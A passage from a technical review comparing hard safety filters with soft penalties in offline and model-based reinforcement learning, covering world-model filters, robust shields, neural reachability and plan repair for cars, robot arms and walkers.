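Neither method was designed to keep a system within safety limits, and uncertainty about the next state is a poor measure of danger. The five braking models predict exactly the same position for the car after it coasts for 0.1 s, but after full braking they predict different speeds, between 9.4 and 9.6 m/s. A rule against uncertain next states would therefore count against braking, the only action that can save the car, but not against coasting.

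### When all the models make the same mistake

Dynamics models trained on the same dry-road log may all learn that the car brakes at 5 m/s². On a wet road, their predictions will still agree but will all be wrong, so neither a hard cut-off nor a soft penalty based on disagreement will detect the error. Calibrating the cut-off's threshold on held-out data does not help, because those data also come from the dry road.

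World models that predict from camera images can hide errors in a second way. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained such models on four simulated tasks and measured the disagreement among five networks that each predicted the next latent. They then started long predictions from unfamiliar states. When a comparison model predicted the robot's physical state directly, its predictions became unstable and disagreement rose, so the error was visible. The latent predictions instead tended to drift back to familiar regions, where the networks agreed even though the real system was somewhere else. If those regions had high rewards, the model also overestimated the reward. Berger and colleagues caution that their plots of this drift are qualitative evidence.

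Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, showed that such errors can cause a safety filter to fail. They trained an image-based world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Three existing filters that work on latents let the car hit an obstacle. The simplest, LatentSafe, uses a fixed learned safety value and cannot detect the change.

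The second filter was UNISafe, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, which treats unfamiliar latents as failures. Its disagreement score stayed below the threshold until the collision. Cao and Bansal found no noticeable difference between scores inside and outside the slippery zone across the car's positions and headings.

ACoFi, the third filter, comes from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. After each step, it compares the safety value it predicted for the last action with an updated value that uses the new observation. If the updated values often indicate more danger than predicted, ACoFi requires a larger margin before it lets the task policy act. Otherwise, it reduces the margin. In the slippery zone, the measured error stayed at zero for several steps because both values came from a network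 that had learned the wrong dynamics.

ACoFi reduced violations compared with a fixed threshold in its own tests, on a simulated car and a Safety Gymnasium task. But its guarantee has the same weakness. It limits the long-run share of task actions that lead to a learned safety value beyond the chosen margin. The paper calls this a soft guarantee and connects it to real safety by assuming that errors in the learned value rise when the real danger does, an assumption that fails for the slippery car.

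### Widening the margin from observed errors

Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the world model's predictions with what the cameras record. At each step:

1. An encoder turns the new observation into a latent $z_t$, and the filter measures its distance from the predicted latent, $e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$.
2. An adaptive rule uses the errors so far to set a radius $q$.
3. The filter predicts the next latent $\hat z_{t+1}$ under the proposed action and searches the surrounding region for the most dangerous latent:

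$$\bar V = \max_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\| \,\le\, \min(q,\,q_{\max})} V(z).$$

4. If $\bar V$ is positive or too close to zero, the backup policy takes over.

The adaptive rule is designed to keep the share of errors that exceed the radius near a chosen target, which was 20% in the arm experiments. When an error exceeds the radius, the rule lowers the share allowed at the next step by 4 percentage points, which tends to enlarge the radius. When an error stays within the radius, the rule raises the allowed share by 1 point. These changes balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. The cap $q_{\max}$ keeps the search away from latents that don't correspond to anything physical.

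When the car entered the slippery zone, it travelled further at each step than the model predicted. The prediction error jumped, the radius grew, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

The method's guarantee about prediction errors is loose. With the settings for the simulated arm, there is at least a 95% probability that errors exceed the radius on no more than a fraction $0.3 + 17/T$ of the steps in a run of $T$ steps. For a run of 100 steps, that limit is 47%. The guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which is doubtful after a change in the dynamics. Cao and Bansal state that the filter is reactive and offers no formal guarantee of safety.

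They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 scripted runs, of which 1,286 ended in failure. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. They then changed the model's time step from 0.1 s to 0.05 or 0.2 s, or delayed its observations by up to four steps. Under these changes, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it kept classifying states as unfamiliar and often stalled the arm before it finished the task.

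A real arm then used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. For each of three conditions, the researchers used each of the four filters to replay 20 runs that had originally succeeded and 20 that had failed, for a total of 480 runs.

- In normal conditions, all the filters rescued a substantial number of the failed runs.
- When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and the new filter prevented many, UNISafe because it recognised the movement as unfamiliar.
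- With observations delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued half as many runs as the new one.

These results support using observed errors, but only the slippery car test changed the physics of the system. The arm tests changed the model's timing, the camera delay or the robot's movement. Replaying recorded actions also cannot show whether a task policy would have finished the job after the filter intervened.

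The braking car would observe prediction errors too late to stop in time. It coasts the same way on wet and dry roads, so the first error appears when it brakes at 10 m, which is 2.5 m past the last point where it could have stopped. Testing the brakes gently at 20 m would reveal worn brakes that deliver only 80% of the braking the controller requests, but not a wet road, which limits only hard braking.

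### Preparing for the worst plausible outcome

Another option is to build caution into the safety value before the robot runs. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, do this with a method called LUCID. Their world model predicts a probability distribution over the next latent. During training, an adversary shifts this distribution towards danger, subject to two limits. It must stay within a calibrated distance of the original prediction, and the latents it produces must resemble those in the log. If $\mathcal F(z,a)$ is the set of distributions within these limits, the safety value satisfies

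$$V(z) = \max\Big\{h(z),\; \min_a\, \max_{f \in \mathcal F(z,a)} \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim f}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the reachability recursion with an extra maximum over possible dynamics, so the controller chooses the best action against the worst plausible outcome.

Seo and Bajcsy first tried it on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid calculation gave the correct feasible set. In one version, the steering direction flipped at random. In the other, random disturbances pushed the car off its path. The table lists the share of safe states that each filter rejected, then the share of unsafe states that it accepted.

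| Filter | Steering flips | Position disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Original predictions only | 0.6% / 13.0% | 0.0% / 33.7% |
| LUCID | 3.7% / 4.6% | 2.3% / 6.6% |
| LUCID, half the calibrated distance | 1.1% / 13.6% | 0.1% / 27.1% |
| LUCID, twice the calibrated distance | 12.6% / 2.2% | 73.3% / 0.7% |
| LUCID, latents need not resemble the log | 38.1% / 0.1% | 75.9% / 0.0% |

When the filters ran, LUCID lowered the failure rate from 11.4% to 3.8% with steering flips and from 21.8% to 2.1% with position disturbances. The table also shows that robustness and conservatism are closely linked. Doubling the distance the adversary may move made the filter reject almost three quarters of the safe states in one version, while halving it let through most of the errors LUCID was meant to prevent. The adversary must also stay realistic, or it can produce a failure after almost any action.

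The same pattern appeared when a simulated arm tilted one block to slide another onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied between runs, and the robot could not observe them. With one task policy, a filter using the original predictions had a 45% success rate and a 54% failure rate, compared with 73% and 19% for LUCID. Without the requirement that latents resemble the log, success fell to zero.

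The researchers also replayed 100 successful human-controlled runs under 20 different sets of physical properties. With LUCID, 77 of the 100 avoided failure under all 20, compared with 11 for the filter using the original predictions. But the average success rate was only slightly higher, at 34% compared with 31%. LUCID mostly turned failures into runs that ended safely without finishing the task. When a real robot arm served a fried egg from spatulas with different surfaces, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

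Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that LUCID can prepare only for outcomes its world model has learned to represent. The simulated car's log contained the same random disturbances as the test. A log of dry-road driving would contain no wet-road braking, so the adversary could not choose a realistic wet-road outcome. Cao and Bansal's filter can respond to changes missing from the log if their effects become visible while the system is still in a feasible state.

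### Shields built from transition counts

For systems with a finite number of states, a designer can bound some model errors by counting. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probability of each transition from a log and put an interval around it. If the log contains the action $N$ times in that state, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

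$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the true value lies outside. With $\delta = 0.001$, this is about 0.195 for 100 recorded attempts and 0.02 for 10,000. Suppose 2% of recorded attempts to cross a patch of ice ended in a hole. In the worst case, the true probability is about 21% with the smaller log and 4% with the larger one. A shield with a 20% limit would forbid the crossing in the first case and permit it in the second.

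The shield applies the same worst-case reasoning over several steps. If $p(s)$ is the probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state, its worst-case value satisfies

$$p(s) = \max_a\, \min_{P}\, \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,p(s'),$$

where the minimum covers all transition probabilities within the intervals. The shield permits an action if the worst-case probability of failure after it is below the limit. If no action qualifies, it permits those closest to the safest one. In the experiments, the intervals contained all the true probabilities with a probability of at least 90%, in which case every action that met the limit was as safe as the shield required. The guarantee ignores risks the controller has already taken, so the risk adds up over a run, as it does with a calibrated filter.

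Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to two offline learners. One of them, DUIPI, already subtracts a penalty for the variance of its estimates, so the experiment shows what a worst-case cut-off adds to an uncertainty penalty. Across four tasks, with each experiment repeated 1,000 times, the shielded learners generally did better when data were scarce and about as well when data were plentiful. In the largest task, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs. On a frozen lake with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

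Here a hard rule improved both safety and reward despite an inaccurate model, which counts against the view that model errors favour penalties. However, the researchers gave the shield information about which transitions were possible and which states were unsafe. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for an environment learned from samples, and lets the learner approach the best reward as the model improves. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a designer who finds planning for the worst case too cautious can build an optimistic shield from the same intervals, but this loses the protection against estimation errors.

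The intervals account for limited data, but not for changes in the system after the log ends. Ten thousand stops on a dry road would produce a narrow interval around the dry-road value. On a wet road, the shield would still use that interval, which would allow less room for error than one learned from a hundred dry-road stops.

### Penalties under changed dynamics

Policies trained with soft constraints also fail when the dynamics change. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) trained policies to meet average limits on ten simulated tasks, then altered the physics. The policies exceeded their limits by more than before and earned less reward. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the problem that changed dynamics can easily make a policy violate limits it met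 in training. Neither study used offline learning.

Evidence from offline learning is about reward rather than violations. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a hopping robot on its own data and on data from a version with restricted joints. When they changed how the robot moved during testing, reward fell by 40.9% after a medium change and 72.4% after a large one. The losses were greater when they used only a tenth of the robot's own data. Their method selects which data to learn from and has no uncertainty penalty, so the result shows that offline policies can be fragile, but not that penalties cause this.

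Their own method, DROCO, does use a penalty. Several models predict the next state, and the method compares the value $V_r(s')$ of the recorded next state with the lowest value among the predictions $s'_1,\dots,s'_N$. For data from the altered robot, the training target becomes

$$r + \gamma\Big[V_r(s') - \beta\big(V_r(s') - \min_i V_r(s'_i)\big)\Big].$$

With $\beta = 0$, the method ignores the predictions. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty depends only on the worst prediction. Intermediate weights give a compromise between the two.

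DROCO was less fragile than two methods without this penalty. After a small change to the joints of a running robot, DROCO lost 19.3% of its reward, while the other two each lost more than half. After a small change to the robot's body shape, DROCO lost 42.1% and the others lost 62.4% and 78.9%. Qiao and colleagues attribute DROCO's larger loss after the body change to its training data, which included altered joints but no altered bodies. LUCID's filter has the same limitation because it depends on the variation in its log.

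As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, give the clearest account of how a penalty can keep a cost limit when the model is wrong. They train policies in simulators with varied physics, and show that the average cost across the simulators can understate the real cost. The possible difference is at most

$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma} \times \text{(average mismatch per step)},$$

where the mismatch is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, and $L$ measures how quickly future cost can change from one state to another. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the mismatch counts 99 times $L$, so a small error at each step can add up to a large extra cost.

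SPiDR adds a penalty to each action's cost in proportion to how much the simulators disagree about the next state. The policy provably meets the real cost limit if the penalty is at least as large as the term for the mismatch between the simulators and the real system. Policies trained this way met their limits on two real robots. Measuring the mismatch requires data from the real system, so SPiDR uses the simulators' disagreement as a substitute, which works best if the real dynamics are close to the simulated range. SPiDR also needs simulators with adjustable physics, and its limit applies to average cost.

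Soft penalties can withstand model errors only if the designer adds a penalty term for the worst case, much as the designer of a hard filter adds a margin. Both methods depend on having some indication of how wrong the model is.

Logged data also make it hard to tell whether the correction was large enough. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies a method that combines a limit on safety costs with a requirement to stay close to recorded treatments to hospital records of sepsis patients. Estimated mortality was 78% lower than under the clinicians' decisions. The estimate comes from past records, not from patients treated with the method, and it could be wrong if new patients respond differently.

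### A test with changed brakes

None of these studies gives a cut-off and a penalty the same safety estimate and then changes the dynamics. V-OCBF is tested with random action noise, but this is not an equivalent test because random errors partly cancel out. Researchers could train both controllers from one log of a car that brakes at 5 m/s², then adjust the cut-off's margin and the penalty's weight until both controllers have the same violation rate on that car. They would then keep these settings fixed, reduce the real braking to 4.5, 4 and 3.5 m/s², and record how often each controller hits the wall, how fast, and how much reward it earns. If penalties degrade more gently, the penalty controller's collisions should increase more slowly than the cut-off controller's or happen at lower speeds.

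The log should come in two versions, one with some wet-road driving and one with none. In the first, the models can disagree about braking, and a soft penalty might do better than a hard filter because it weighs that disagreement instead of rejecting every action that any one model predicts is unsafe. In the second, the calculations above suggest that both controllers would fail at about the same point, because neither would have any signal that the models are wrong.

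A further comparison would give both controllers the observed prediction errors. Cao and Bansal used these errors only to widen a filter's margin, but a penalty could also grow with them. If the two controllers then performed equally well, the benefit would come from the observed errors and not from refusing actions.

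## Whether feasibility checks scale to high-dimensional tasks

Lu and colleagues also object that hard feasibility filters scale poorly to larger tasks. Two numbers describe the braking car, but a simulated two-legged walker needs 17 and a camera image contains thousands. The objection covers three separate problems. Someone has to compute the feasible set before the controller runs, and at run time the controller has to check each proposal and find one that passes. Computing the exact set becomes impossible well before 17 variables. Checking a proposal still takes little computation, and the difficulty of finding one that passes depends mostly on how long the plans are.

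### Why grids stop at about six variables

A grid stores one safety value for each combination of the state variables. With 100 points per variable, that makes 10,000 cells for the car's two variables, a million for three variables and a trillion for six. At four bytes per value, the six-variable grid fills 4 terabytes. The calculation also has to update every cell repeatedly. A computer that updates a billion cells per second would need about 17 minutes for one pass over the six-variable grid and 32 years for one pass over a nine-variable grid.

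Using fewer points per variable helps only a little. The race-car grid described earlier had about 44 points for each of its five variables. In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) put the practical limit at five variables and note that attempts at seven used very coarse grids, on which numerical errors built up quickly. Coarse grids also miss detail. In the braking-car example, if the grid stores speeds only every 2 m/s, the stopping distance jumps from 32.4 m at 18 m/s to 40 m at 20 m/s.

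### Replacing the grid with a network

DeepReach trains a neural network to output the safety value for any state and time. Let $V(s,t)$ be the worst violation between time $t$ and the end of a fixed horizon, $F(s,a,w)$ the rate at which the state changes, and $w$ a disturbance such as wind. With the sign convention used here, the correct function satisfies

$$\max\Big\{\, h(s) - V(s,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_a \max_w \nabla V(s,t)\cdot F(s,a,w) \Big\} = 0.$$

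This is the continuous-time version of the reachability recursion. In each training round, DeepReach draws about 65,000 random states and times, computes the left side of the equation from the network's derivatives, and adjusts the network to bring the result closer to zero. It therefore needs no examples of correct safety values. The correct value at the end of the horizon is $h(s)$, so training starts there and works backwards in time.

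For the braking car over a long horizon, $V$ no longer changes with time, so only the last term of this error matters. For the correct value, $v^2/10 - d$, this term is $v(1 - 5/5) = 0$ under full braking. If the network has instead learned $v^2/12 - d$, which would be right for brakes of 6 m/s², the term is $v(1 - 5/6)$, or about 1.7 at 10 m/s. If it has learned $v^2/8 - d$, which would be right for brakes of 4 m/s², the term is −2.5 at the same speed. The error is therefore positive when the learned value is too optimistic and negative when it is too cautious, but DeepReach penalises both equally.

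Training took about 16 hours for an encounter between two aircraft with three state variables, 17 hours for a version with six, 20 hours for three vehicles with nine, and 25 hours for two cars passing a stranded vehicle with ten. The small increase from three variables to six is weak evidence that the method scales, because the six-variable problem describes the same encounter using each aircraft's own position and heading instead of their relative ones, and its safety value is no more complicated. Bansal and Tomlin make this point and do not expect the method to avoid exponential growth in general. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, a 2026 paper that builds on DeepReach, says that the method uses data inefficiently and has particular trouble with high-dimensional systems that have complex dynamics. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026)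 describes several attempts to improve the training, including one that starts from approximate solutions found by a predictive controller.

The three-vehicle problem shows why checking all the vehicles together can be worth the extra variables. Engineers usually avoid large problems by checking each pair of vehicles separately, which takes only a small grid. Pairwise checks can miss collisions, because an aircraft that turns away from a pursuer may turn into the path of a third aircraft. DeepReach found states where the pursuer could force the other two to collide, although every pairwise check had classified those states as safe.

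### What is lost without a proof

A network trained on random samples can be wrong between them, and Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that this makes safety guarantees difficult. Givens and colleagues measured how often the errors overstate safety. Across four systems with 3 to 13 variables, DeepReach violated the conditions for a cautious safety value at 25% to 52% of sampled states, compared with 1% to 3% for their own method, ConDR.

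The difference affected collision rates when the networks served as filters in systems too large for a grid. With three vehicles and nine variables, 15.5% of runs ended in a collision without a filter, 12.6% with DeepReach and 4.2% with ConDR. For a quadrotor with 13 variables, DeepReach lowered the rate only slightly, from 8.5% to 8.1%, while ConDR lowered it to 5.2%. Nobody could check whether the starting states were feasible, so some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable.

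Statistical testing can correct part of the error. Givens and colleagues sampled 200,000 states and times, found an error bound that holds for at least 99% of them with 99.9% confidence, and used it to enlarge the unsafe region. In the six-variable encounter, the true unsafe region covers 7.4% of the state space, while the enlarged region covered 9.4% with ConDR and 12.9% with DeepReach. In the nine-variable problem, the enlarged region covered 24.7% with ConDR and 37.9% with DeepReach, but the true figure is unknown, so we can't tell how much of the enlarged region is unnecessary.

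The number of samples needed for such a bound does not depend on the number of variables, which makes the approach attractive for large systems. However, the remaining 1% can lie anywhere, including next to the boundary, where a filter intervenes most often. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a related correction that limits the probability that a state in the corrected safe set is unsafe. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that such guarantees remain probabilistic and that the resulting set need not be close to the true one.

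A formal proof has to cover every state. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses a solver that searches for a state where the network's error exceeds a chosen bound and can prove that no such state exists. If the solver finds one, the network is trained further and the search is repeated. The paper illustrates this with a 16-neuron network on a system that, much like the braking car, has only position and speed. One search found a counterexample within 22 seconds, and after more training the next search found none. DeepReach handles big problems with far larger networks, which have three layers of 512 neurons.

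*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) tries to make proofs easier by searching the state space more systematically, because a few scattered counterexamples correct the network only locally. It first learns the dynamics from sampled data, so a proof about the value network is only as reliable as the learned dynamics. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) addresses this by adding calibrated error intervals to a learned dynamics model. It then checks whether the system is likely to stay safe for a fixed number of steps, which again gives a probability.

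In offline control, designers can estimate the feasible set even when a task has many variables. FISOR learns one from logs of robots with dozens of sensor readings, and Oh and colleagues built working filters for observations of 72 numbers. But proving that the estimate is right has not scaled to such tasks.

### Checking a proposal

Once a network has learned the safety value, checking an action takes one evaluation of the network, whether the state has two variables or seventy. A barrier filter must also solve a quadratic program with one unknown per motor. If the dynamics are linear in the action, the backup action can be just as easy to find, because the safest setting for each motor is usually one of its limits, and the slope of the safety value shows which one. Filters that work on a world model's latents apply the same kind of check to camera images after an encoder compresses them.

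Rollout-based filters need more computation because they simulate many steps for each proposal, but this computation grows with the length of the simulation, not exponentially with the number of variables. The objection that filters scale poorly is therefore weakest when applied to run-time checking.

### When almost every plan fails

A filter that rejects whole plans leaves the planner with nothing to choose unless at least one sampled plan passes. If each of $H$ steps passes independently with probability $p$, a plan passes with probability $p^H$. For 40 steps, about one plan in eight passes when $p = 0.95$, and about one in 7,500 when $p = 0.8$. To have a 99% chance that at least one plan passes, the planner must sample 34 plans when $p = 0.95$ and about 35,000 when $p = 0.8$.

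The steps in a real plan are not independent, which usually raises the share of plans that pass. Suppose half the plans come from a good family whose steps pass 99.9% of the time, and half from a bad family whose steps pass 90% of the time. The average pass rate per step is still about 95%, but almost half of all plans pass, because nearly all the good ones do. But if the planner hardly ever proposes a safe plan from a particular state, sampling more plans there wastes time.

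Shorter plans also help, since 41% of four-step plans pass when $p = 0.8$. But a short plan can end in a state from which failure is unavoidable, like the car at 9 m, so the filter also has to check what can happen after the plan ends.

### Choosing footsteps for a humanoid

*Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters* (Ioannidis, Reda and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a simulated humanoid that climbs platforms, steps over hurdles and walks around obstacles. A diffusion model proposes plans of four footsteps, and an existing controller turns the footsteps into torques for 21 joints. A viability filter uses the humanoid's posture, its movement and the terrain to predict how well each plan will go.

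The researchers first trained a filter on recorded walks. For the platform task, they collected 500,000 examples, including 150,000 failed plans. The diffusion model learned only from the successes, while the filter learned from all the examples. Each successful footstep earned a reward of 1, and the filter learned to predict the total reward, with each later step counting 75% as much as the one before.

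A second version of the filter was trained on new walks that used the diffusion model's own plans. Its training target added the value of the best plan available after the next footstep, so the filter could account for falls beyond the current plan. If the humanoid never falls, the value is $1/(1-0.75) = 4$. If it falls after $k$ successful steps, the value is $4(1 - 0.75^k)$. The paper's example cut-off, 95% of the maximum, would therefore reject a plan certain to lead to a fall within ten steps, but could pass one that leads to a later fall.

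The experiments used no cut-off. The controller carried out the first footstep of the highest-value plan and then planned again. The "filter" therefore only ranked the plans, so the controller always acted on one, even if all of them were bad. The table shows success rates over five sets of 20 episodes.

| Task | Diffusion model alone | With filter trained on recorded walks | With filter trained on new walks |
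|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm platform | 81% | 97% | 97% |
| 60 cm platform | 64% | 82% | 88% |
| 65 cm platform | 21% | 39% | 68% |
| 25 cm hurdle | 52% | 93% | 100% |
| 35 cm hurdle | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Obstacle of 1.5 m radius | 0% | not tested | 99% |

The diffusion model had no information about the hurdles or obstacles, so the gains on those tasks came from choosing well among its plans. The filter trained on recorded walks achieved much of the improvement without new trials, which is encouraging for offline control. It fell furthest behind at 65 cm, a height beyond the joint controller's training range. Ioannidis and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the recorded walks having come from a simple random generator rather than the diffusion model.

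They also compared their method with guided sampling, which nudges a plan away from the obstacle while the diffusion model generates it. Guided sampling succeeded in 63% to 67% of episodes, compared with 99% for the viability filter. Generating one guided plan took 0.387 s. Generating and ranking 100 unguided plans took 0.105 s, and 400 took only 0.123 s because the computer processed them in parallel. About 50 plans were enough for the best results.

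Guidance is a soft penalty, but it and the viability filter used different scores, so this result doesn't show that filters are better than penalties. The guidance term measured only the distance to the obstacle, while the filter used a learned estimate of which footsteps the humanoid could manage. A penalty based on the learned score might have done equally well. The experiment does show that a learned estimate of future failure can work for a body with dozens of joint readings, and that sampling is practical when plans are short.

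### Repairing plans instead of rejecting them

When almost every long plan contains a bad step, a planner can correct the steps instead of discarding the plan. *DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) corrects steps that are physically impossible. Starting from the first state, it replaces each planned next state with the closest one the robot can reach, then continues from the corrected state.

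The basic version finds the reachable states by simulating every combination of the motors' extreme settings and assuming that the states between the results are reachable too. A robot with $m$ motors has $2^m$ such combinations, so each step takes 8 simulations for a hopping robot with 3 motors, 64 for a walker with 6, and 4,096 for a four-legged robot with 12. Another version needs only two simulations per step, regardless of the number of motors. The diffusion model predicts actions along with states, and the first simulation shows where each action leads. A small network then adjusts the action to bring the result closer to the planned state, and the second simulation gives the next state.

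Repairs can also accumulate errors, because the closest reachable state at one step may lead away from the rest of the plan. In one example, the hopping robot's repaired path drifted far from the original even though a feasible path lay close by. Bouvier and colleagues also found that the robot's survival rate was 27% when they repaired its plans from the first, very noisy stage of generation and 65% when they began repairs later.

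The version that needs less computation raised survival from 58% to 86% for the simulated walker and from 65% to 87% for a quadcopter when each robot followed its whole plan without feedback. On a real four-legged robot walking 3 m along a corridor, repaired plans succeeded in 23 of 30 trials and unrepaired plans in 10 of 30. Each set of 30 trials used only three different plans, so the result is less certain than it would be with 30 different plans. Bouvier and colleagues had access to a simulator and left learning one from logged data to future work. In an offline setting, errors in the learned model would directly cause errors in the repaired plan.

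A repaired plan may still be unsafe. Suppose the car is 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and a plan has it stop within 5 m, which is more than the brakes can do. The repair replaces this with full braking, which needs 10 m, so the car can follow the repaired plan but hits the wall. A designer has to check safety after the repair, or repair feasibility and safety together.

Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, combine the two for a simulated self-driving car. At every stage of generation, a tracking controller converts the planned path into motion that a simple car model can follow. A barrier function based on the distance to other vehicles then corrects the speed but not the steering, so the car stays on its planned path. The next stage starts from the corrected plan.

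PC-Diffuser collided in 10.3% of 68 traffic scenarios in which the original planner always collided. Five other safety methods added to the same planner had collision rates of 74% to 89%. PC-Diffuser also raised the overall driving score on the full set of scenarios from 0.83 to 0.88. Correcting the plan only once, at the end, gave a collision rate of 16.9%. Planning with a single correction took 1.5 times as long as the original planner, while repeated correction took five times as long and allowed only two plans per second.

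This approach scales well with traffic because each nearby vehicle adds one constraint instead of several grid dimensions, but its guarantee is weaker. Ku and Lyu prove that a safe speed always exists because the car can choose a speed of zero, but the formula for the safe speed doesn't limit braking or account for the other vehicle's movement. For the braking car, this amounts to treating 9 m as feasible, as if the car could stop instantly. Like V-OCBF, the filter contains slack variables. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated traffic that sometimes surrounds the car unrealistically.

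### A filter that loosens as data arrive

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) present Dyna-SAuR, a method for systems with unknown dynamics whose safety filter becomes less restrictive as it gathers data. The method trains a group of dynamics models on an initial log, then trains the filter in simulated runs that end if the system fails or enters a region where the models are too uncertain. A task policy then collects new data on the real system with the filter in place. Retraining the models on the larger dataset expands the region where their predictions are reliable, and the cycle repeats.

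For each state, a network chooses a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions, so the filter doesn't have to compute a feasible set over all states. The filter moves a forbidden action to the closest allowed one. The boundary needs only one number per motor. For the car, with braking between 0 and 5 m/s², a setting of 0.1 would forbid braking below 0.5 m/s², and a setting of 0.9 would forbid braking below 4.5 m/s². Training rewards the network for staying safe and subtracts a small soft penalty for strict boundaries, which helps to make the hard filter permissive.

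Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that balances a pole, which has four state variables, and on the walker, which has 17. On both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty on expected cost. It earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on the cart and about the same on the walker. But Dyna-SAuR also had a dynamics model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter.

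In the cart task, the initial data lay far from the goal, so the region of reliable predictions had to grow substantially before the cart could reach it. A purely offline method would have to stop after the first cycle, when its filter would still keep the cart near the logged states. On the walker, the region grew less and performance levelled off, which Eisele and colleagues describe as a limitation in high-dimensional spaces. Predictions in these spaces can be uncertain in many more directions, and each new run explores only a few of them.

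### Do penalties scale better?

With a penalty, the controller doesn't have to search for a proposal that passes, because it can always take the highest-scoring one, but it still has to estimate danger. Warning the car at 9 m requires a prediction of future violations, and a penalty method has to learn that prediction from the same log, with the same number of inputs, as a filter. If the network misses a trap between three vehicles, neither method gives a warning. The penalty method may appear to scale better only because it doesn't signal when it has no safe options left.

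Limits on average cost have one advantage in large systems, because the number of test runs needed to measure an average does not depend on the number of state variables. For example, if 3,000 independent runs contain no violation, the violation rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Proving that a filter is correct, by contrast, means covering every state it might encounter, although a designer can also test a filtered controller with repeated runs. Offline control rules out such runs before deployment, so both approaches must rely on an estimate learned from the log, which becomes harder to check as the number of variables grows.

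### A test with a known answer

Experiments on large systems rarely have a correct feasible set for comparison, so researchers cannot tell whether a failure comes from the estimate or from the way the controller uses it. Several braking cars, each approaching its own wall, would solve this problem. Ten cars have 20 state variables, far too many for a grid, but the exact safety value is simply the largest of the individual ones:

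$$V(s) = \max_i \Big\{ \frac{v_i^2}{10} - d_i \Big\}.$$

Researchers could scramble the variables so that a network cannot easily treat the cars separately, then train one danger estimator on a log and use it in three controllers, one with a cut-off, one with a repair step and one with a penalty. They would increase the number of cars from one to twenty and the plan length from 4 to 40 steps, while keeping the log size and computing time fixed. At each size, they would tune the controllers to give up the same amount of reward, then count the crashes and record how often no proposal passed the cut-off.

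If crashes rose equally fast for all three as the number of cars grew, the danger estimate would be the bottleneck, and replacing the cut-off with a penalty would not help. If the cut-off did worse only on long plans, the problem would be finding acceptable plans, which repair or shorter plans might solve. Penalties would scale better only if they kept crashes lower with the same danger estimate, even when the cut-off had plenty of acceptable plans to choose from.
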